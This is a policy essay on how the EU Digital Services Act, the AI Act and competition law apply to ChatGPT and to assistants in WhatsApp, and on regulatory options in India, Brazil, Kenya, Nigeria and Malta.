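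OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 120.4 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature each month, and later raised the figure to 159.1 million. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Only Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, already had that status, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The companies supply their own figures, which the Commission publishes without endorsing their counting methods. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives its newest figure as 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September, about four times the threshold for designation.

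The European Commission counts ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act because it can search the web to answer a question. Its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Lawyers had debated whether a chatbot could qualify. The act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a written answer is one such format, so a service doesn't need to show a list of links.

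OpenAI could challenge ChatGPT's designation in court. Amazon and Zalando challenged theirs, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and both lost in the EU's General Court in 2025. But they run online shops, so those rulings didn't settle how the law applies to text that a model writes.

### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

OpenAI first has to assess the "systemic risks" that ChatGPT creates in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. If ChatGPT often gave parents the wrong dose of a fever medicine, the assessment should cover that as a risk to public health. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before it adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

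The company then has to reduce the risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The act suggests some, such as testing algorithms, changing a product's design or putting more resources into detecting risks, but largely leaves the choice to the company. The company also has to consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, including the right to receive information. A filter that blocked every question about medicines would therefore be hard to defend, even if it prevented all wrong doses.

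OpenAI must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance at least once a year. The auditors can ask for data and visit its premises. They can't have done other work for OpenAI on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and no firm may audit the company for more than ten years in a row. If the auditors find problems, OpenAI has a month to set out how it will fix them, or to explain why it won't follow their recommendations.

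Researchers can also apply for data that the company doesn't publish. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the company's EU home country (Ireland for OpenAI) decides whether to approve the request. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch already uses this procedure to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

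This access matters more for an assistant than for a social network, because an assistant's conversations are private. With ChatGPT's logs, researchers could count how often it gave a dangerous answer in a particular language. But the procedure may be slow. PPC Land reports that researchers had withdrawn six of the eight such applications the German regulator had received by the end of 2025. OpenAI can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

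Companies do not have to publish their risk assessments and audits until the second year, according to IEU Monitoring's *Questions & Answers on the publication of risk assessment reports*. The public may therefore not see OpenAI's first reports until 2028, and OpenAI can leave out confidential information.

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission uses this power, but slowly. It designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

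Earlier reports by other companies give reason to doubt that the assessments will be rigorous. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by civil society groups, covers what companies wrote about elections in their second round of reports. It warns that the system will struggle to protect democracy unless future reports contain more that outsiders can measure. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the EU regulators' first yearly overview of risks as largely descriptive and finds it unclear which sources support which claims. OpenAI could do better by publishing unsafe response rates, needless refusals and factual errors for each language, but the act doesn't explicitly require it.

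### Does the act cover answers without a web search?

ChatGPT doesn't search the web for every question, and may answer a parent's question about a medicine from what the model learned in training. The 159.1 million people OpenAI declared are only those who used its search features. Before the designation, Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* identified the key question as whether live search is a separate service or part of ChatGPT as a whole.

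Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation doesn't separate ChatGPT's functions. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system". The act requires OpenAI to assess the risks of such systems along with those of the search engine. In its announcement, the Commission claims the power to investigate the functions behind a designated service and "any related system", which supports a broad reading.

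The law could also be read more narrowly. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its private messages, so the extra rules can apply to only part of an app. OpenAI could argue that a model isn't searching when it answers from its training.

The broad reading, which covers an assistant's answers whether or not it searched the web, seems better. The same model writes both kinds of answer, and a wrong drug dose is equally dangerous in either. Under the narrow reading, a company could also reduce its duties by making its assistant search less often, which would probably make the answers worse. But the act's definition is about searching websites, and no court seems to have decided how far it extends.

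Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a platform as well as a search engine because it lets people make their own versions of the assistant and share them. This classification matters because the act imposes some duties, including one about language, only on platforms.

How the law treats an assistant inside another app depends on the app. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). Grok's network, X, is already a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under X's existing duties.

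Meta AI in WhatsApp is harder to classify. The Commission designated WhatsApp that same month, but because of the 51.7 million people who use Channels, its feature for broadcasting posts to followers. The extra duties would cover Meta AI, which is already a default interface for WhatsApp's users, only if regulators treated it as a system related to Channels or found some other basis.

### What a fixed threshold misses

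The threshold of 45 million is about 10% of the EU's population, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. The Commission has to adjust it if the EU's population grows or shrinks by at least 5%. Another country that copied the number instead of the percentage would set its threshold at a very different share of its population.

| Place | Approximate population | 10% of the population | Share needed to reach 45 million |
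|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 450 million | 45 million | 10% |
| Ethiopia | 120 million | 12 million | 38% |
| Myanmar | 50 million | 5 million | 90% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 7 million | 700,000 | impossible |
| Malta | 570,000 | 57,000 | impossible |

Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar in 2018, roughly 40% of the population. That would have been far above a threshold of 10% of the population, but less than half of a threshold of 45 million users.

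A gateway inside the EU can also fall below the fixed number. If everyone in the Netherlands and Belgium used one Dutch-language assistant and nobody else did, it would have about 30 million users, too few to trigger the extra duties. ChatGPT's duties cover Malta only because ChatGPT has so many users in larger countries.

A country of 50 million could instead set its threshold at 5 million users, but the full set of EU duties might then be too expensive. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform to comply, the lower one from a research centre of the technology industry's association. The $150 million works out to about 94 cents for each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million declared users, but it would be $30 each for 5 million users. The real difference would be smaller because a company that already complies in Europe could reuse much of the work.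 Even so, a smaller country would get better value from a few specific duties, such as safety tests in its main languages, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars rather than millions.

A percentage would still measure only reach, so it would miss a service that 3% of a poor country's people depend on entirely.

### Does any duty concern language?

The act requires risk assessments to take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one EU country. If ChatGPT gave worse health advice in Maltese than in English, OpenAI would struggle to justify an assessment that ignored the difference. But the act doesn't specify which languages to test, how many questions to ask or how large a gap is acceptable.

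The most precise language rule in the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, but not search engines, to publish the number of moderators for each official EU language, along with their language skills and accuracy. Unless the Commission designates ChatGPT as a platform as well as a search engine, OpenAI doesn't have to publish how many of its staff can check answers or complaints in Maltese, for example. It does have to report ChatGPT's user numbers for each EU country, which will show how many people in Malta use it.

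OpenAI asks public authorities in the EU to contact it in English. If they write in another language, it uses translation software and replies in English. The same policy would be a serious obstacle for ordinary users, though it is only a small inconvenience for a ministry. OpenAI's page doesn't make clear which languages its staff can handle when users complain. The official contact point for EU users is an AI chat, and the page also lists a telephone number.

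### Do EU audits help people elsewhere?

The act covers only systemic risks "in the Union", so OpenAI doesn't have to assess what ChatGPT tells a Vodafone customer in Turkey, and researchers can't use the act to demand data for a study of Ethiopia. The Commission can order a very large service to act in a crisis, but only if the crisis threatens public security or health in the EU, which a war in Tigray would not normally do.

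People elsewhere may still benefit indirectly. The same model usually serves many countries, so a correction that OpenAI makes for French users could also help people in Senegal. Journalists and regulators anywhere can read the published audits and ask why the company did not run the same tests for their country.

Europeans also speak many languages that aren't official in the EU. In a College of Europe brief, Haj Taleb discusses the act's language duties in connection with Arabic and notes that providers have to consider how linguistic differences affect the spread of harm. The act's wording doesn't limit these "linguistic aspects" to official languages. Hundreds of thousands of people from Ethiopia and Eritrea live in the EU. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask OpenAI how safe ChatGPT is in Tigrinya, and any improvement would also reach users in Tigray.

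This may happen, but users outside the EU have no right to it. OpenAI could meet its European duties by adding a filter only for users in the EU, or by testing only the largest EU languages. An audit in Dublin is also unlikely to cover local dangers elsewhere, such as a rumour in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems directly. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains that OpenAI's existing duties under the Act may include risk management, transparency and technical documentation, but don't neatly match those of a very large search engine.

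Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have to evaluate them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a measure of computing power that has little to do with how much people rely on the model. The small models that gave harmful health advice in Hausa are far below that threshold. An operator could make one of them a district's main source of information without triggering these duties.

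The AI Act has strict rules for certain uses, such as hiring and access to public benefits, but an assistant doesn't fall under them merely because people ask it about health. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. This is useful, but it doesn't help a parent judge whether a dose of medicine is right.

### Opening WhatsApp to rival assistants

Competition law can stop a company from making its own assistant the only one available. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface that lets businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp, banning other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, which could previously use it for free. The ban left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant in the app.

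Italy's competition authority was the first in the EU to act against Meta's ban on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp. It widened an existing investigation into how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp, and imposed interim measures (escadas, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). The European Commission opened its own investigation in December. On 4 March 2026 Meta let its rivals back in for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission decided that the fee had much the same effect as the ban.

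On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the order as an interim measure rather than a final finding. The Commission had to show only that Meta appeared to have broken the law and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission could fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover for disobeying it.

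The Commission used ordinary competition law, which forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. According to the law firm Steptoe, if a company has never given rivals access to its system, they can usually demand it only by showing that they can't do without it. An abuse is easier to establish if the company opened the system voluntarily and then withdrew access. Meta might therefore have been in a stronger position if it had never let other assistants into WhatsApp. The precedent could also make other companies more reluctant to open their apps.

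Steptoe adds that the EU's newer Digital Markets Act, which lists duties for the largest technology companies, contained no rule that applied. For instance, the Act can force WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services, but not to admit AI assistants.

Meta objects that the Commission has let OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair point about OpenAI, which can afford a reasonable fee and reaches most of its users through its own app, but it is weaker for small companies. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no details.

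Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The appeal has some chance of succeeding. The Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, and the court suspended them within months.

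EU law also limits mobile plans that exempt chosen apps from data charges. In September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plans break the requirement to treat all internet traffic equally. An operator in Germany therefore probably couldn't copy Vodafone's Turkish offer of free data for ChatGPT.

### Is a choice of assistants enough?

When people can choose between assistants, companies are again under commercial pressure to improve them, and it is harder for a government to suppress an answer. This reduces the need for some other rules. For example, a company has less power over public debate if its users can easily ask another assistant about an election.

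But competition works best on qualities users can judge. People notice if an assistant is slow or writes clumsy Hausa, but a parent usually can't tell that a dose is wrong until the child gets worse. Rivals therefore have little commercial reason to spend money on getting doses right. They might even compete by refusing less often, which would help with harmless questions but make dangerous answers more common.

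A second assistant protects only the people who use it. If one user in 20 asks two assistants a health question, the second can catch at most about one in 20 of the first one's errors, and fewer if both rely on the same mistaken website. In a language with little digital text, all the available assistants may be weak, and letting people choose among them won't make any of them safe.

The order against Meta requires WhatsApp to admit rival assistants, but it doesn't require their providers to show that they have tested them in the languages of the people they will reach. Meta AI is also still the assistant people meet first, and users have to find and add a rival themselves. Keeping several assistants available is therefore a poor substitute for safety testing, even though it is a good remedy for market power.

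### India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

The Commission's order protects users only in Europe. On 30 November 2026, the Indian Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam asked in a headline whether AI assistants had been locked out of WhatsApp, and described Meta as tightening its grip. India's 2016 ban on discriminatory data prices doesn't apply, because it restricts mobile operators, not app owners. But Indian competition law forbids the abuse of a dominant position much as EU law does, so the regulator there could bring a similar case.

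India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries require social media services with more than 5 million registered users to appoint a compliance officer and a complaints officer who live in India. That threshold is less than 0.4% of the population, far lower than the EU's. The requirement covers WhatsApp, where people communicate with one another, but probably not a stand-alone chatbot. Since 2022, intermediaries have also had to offer their rules and user agreements in English or the user's choice of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Facebook would have broken a similar rule in Myanmar until September 2015, when it published its standards in Burmese. The language rule lets people read a company's promises in their own language, but it doesn't require anyone to check an assistant's answers in that language.

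In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival assistants from WhatsApp during an investigation. Brazil's 2014 internet law requires telecom operators to treat traffic equally, but they have long offered free data for WhatsApp. This favours the assistant inside WhatsApp if the free data covers the assistant too.

Brazil's consumer code may be more useful to someone injured by an assistant's answer. It makes companies liable for defective services even if they weren't negligent, and Brazilian courts have applied it to free online services that earn money in other ways. It also requires companies to give consumers clear information about a service, including its health risks, in Portuguese but not in the country's indigenous languages. Lawyers would still have to show that a wrong answer makes the whole service defective, even though people know that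 assistants make mistakes. A judge might more readily find a defect if the assistant had a hidden weakness in one language than if it made an isolated error.

Kenya's constitution gives consumers the right to services of reasonable quality, to the information they need to benefit from them, and to compensation for harm from defects. These rights apply to private companies as well as the state. A Kenyan who received dangerous advice in Kiswahili could argue that the company should have disclosed that it had never tested the assistant in that language. The argument seems plausible but untested, and the slow progress of the Ethiopian case in Kenya's High Court suggests that a ruling would take years.

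Nigeria has shown that an African regulator can penalise a large American company. Its competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over how WhatsApp handled Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. One of the commission's complaints was that Meta had treated Nigerians worse than users in comparable countries. A regulator could extend this reasoning to safety. If a company tests its assistant thoroughly in French and German because of EU law but releases it untested in Hausa and Yoruba, it gives Nigerians less protection than Europeans. The company could reply that a difference in testing isn't unlawful discrimination, particularly where Nigerian law doesn't require tests.

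All four countries therefore have laws that a determined regulator or lawyer could use against a harmful assistant. But most of these laws apply after something has gone wrong. None appears to require a company to test a general assistant in local languages before making it free or building it into a popular app.

### What a government can require by contract

A government that pays for an AI assistant can set conditions in its contract without a new law. Malta's agreement with OpenAI is secret, but OpenAI says the Malta Digital Innovation Authority distributes subscriptions to people who complete a course, including Maltese citizens abroad. OpenAI also describes the partnership as tailored to the country's needs, but none of the public terms cover the assistant's safety when used in Maltese.

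Malta could require OpenAI to test each new version of ChatGPT in Maltese and English before offering it to subscribers, and to publish the results for each language. It could also require OpenAI to have staff who can read complaints in Maltese, correct dangerous answers by a set deadline and let independent researchers run their own tests. OpenAI could report how many subscribers use ChatGPT for health or election questions, without identifying anyone. To measure dependence, the government would also have to survey people about what other sources of information they use.

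Testing and complaint handling would cost little compared with the value of the subscriptions. About 32,000 people had finished the course by November 2026. If all of them had chosen ChatGPT Plus at its usual American price of $20 a month, the subscriptions would be worth about $7.7 million a year. Testing in Maltese would cost perhaps $60,000 at the high end of the earlier estimate, or less than 1% of the subscriptions' value. Two full-time people to handle complaints would add between 1% and 3%. Malta may have paid far less than the list price, which would make these percentages higher.

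A small country may have limited bargaining power because OpenAI doesn't need its money. But OpenAI gains publicity from a national programme and wants other countries to follow Malta's example. Governments that share a language or a region could ask for the same terms together. Malta also had a stronger position than many buyers because it offered people Microsoft's product too, and could have threatened to offer only that.

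The contract's terms will have little effect unless breaking them has consequences. The government could hold back part of the payment until the company publishes its test results, or end the programme if the company leaves dangerous errors uncorrected. Ministers may be reluctant to penalise a project they have promoted, so an independent body should judge whether the company has complied. The contract could also give users the right to enforce some of its terms. Otherwise, someone injured by a wrong answer may have no claim under the contract, because it is between the company and the state.

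Contracts can also make an assistant less open, since a government might ask for milder answers about its own record or for data on who asks about protests. This is a strong reason to publish the terms, except for details, such as the price, that could harm the company's business if disclosed. Showing the contract to one opposition member in confidence, as Malta's minister offered to do, gives much weaker protection.

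If an operator offers free data for an assistant without state money, the government has no contract with the AI company, but it can attach conditions to the operator's licence where national law allows. A regulator in Turkey or Kyrgyzstan could, for example, permit free data for ChatGPT only if the operator also offers it for several health and news sites, publishes safety test results in the local languages and reports how many customers use little besides ChatGPT. The operator would have to obtain the test results from OpenAI or arrange its own tests. These conditions would cover users whom the EU's rules leave out, and the regulator could impose them before the offer begins.
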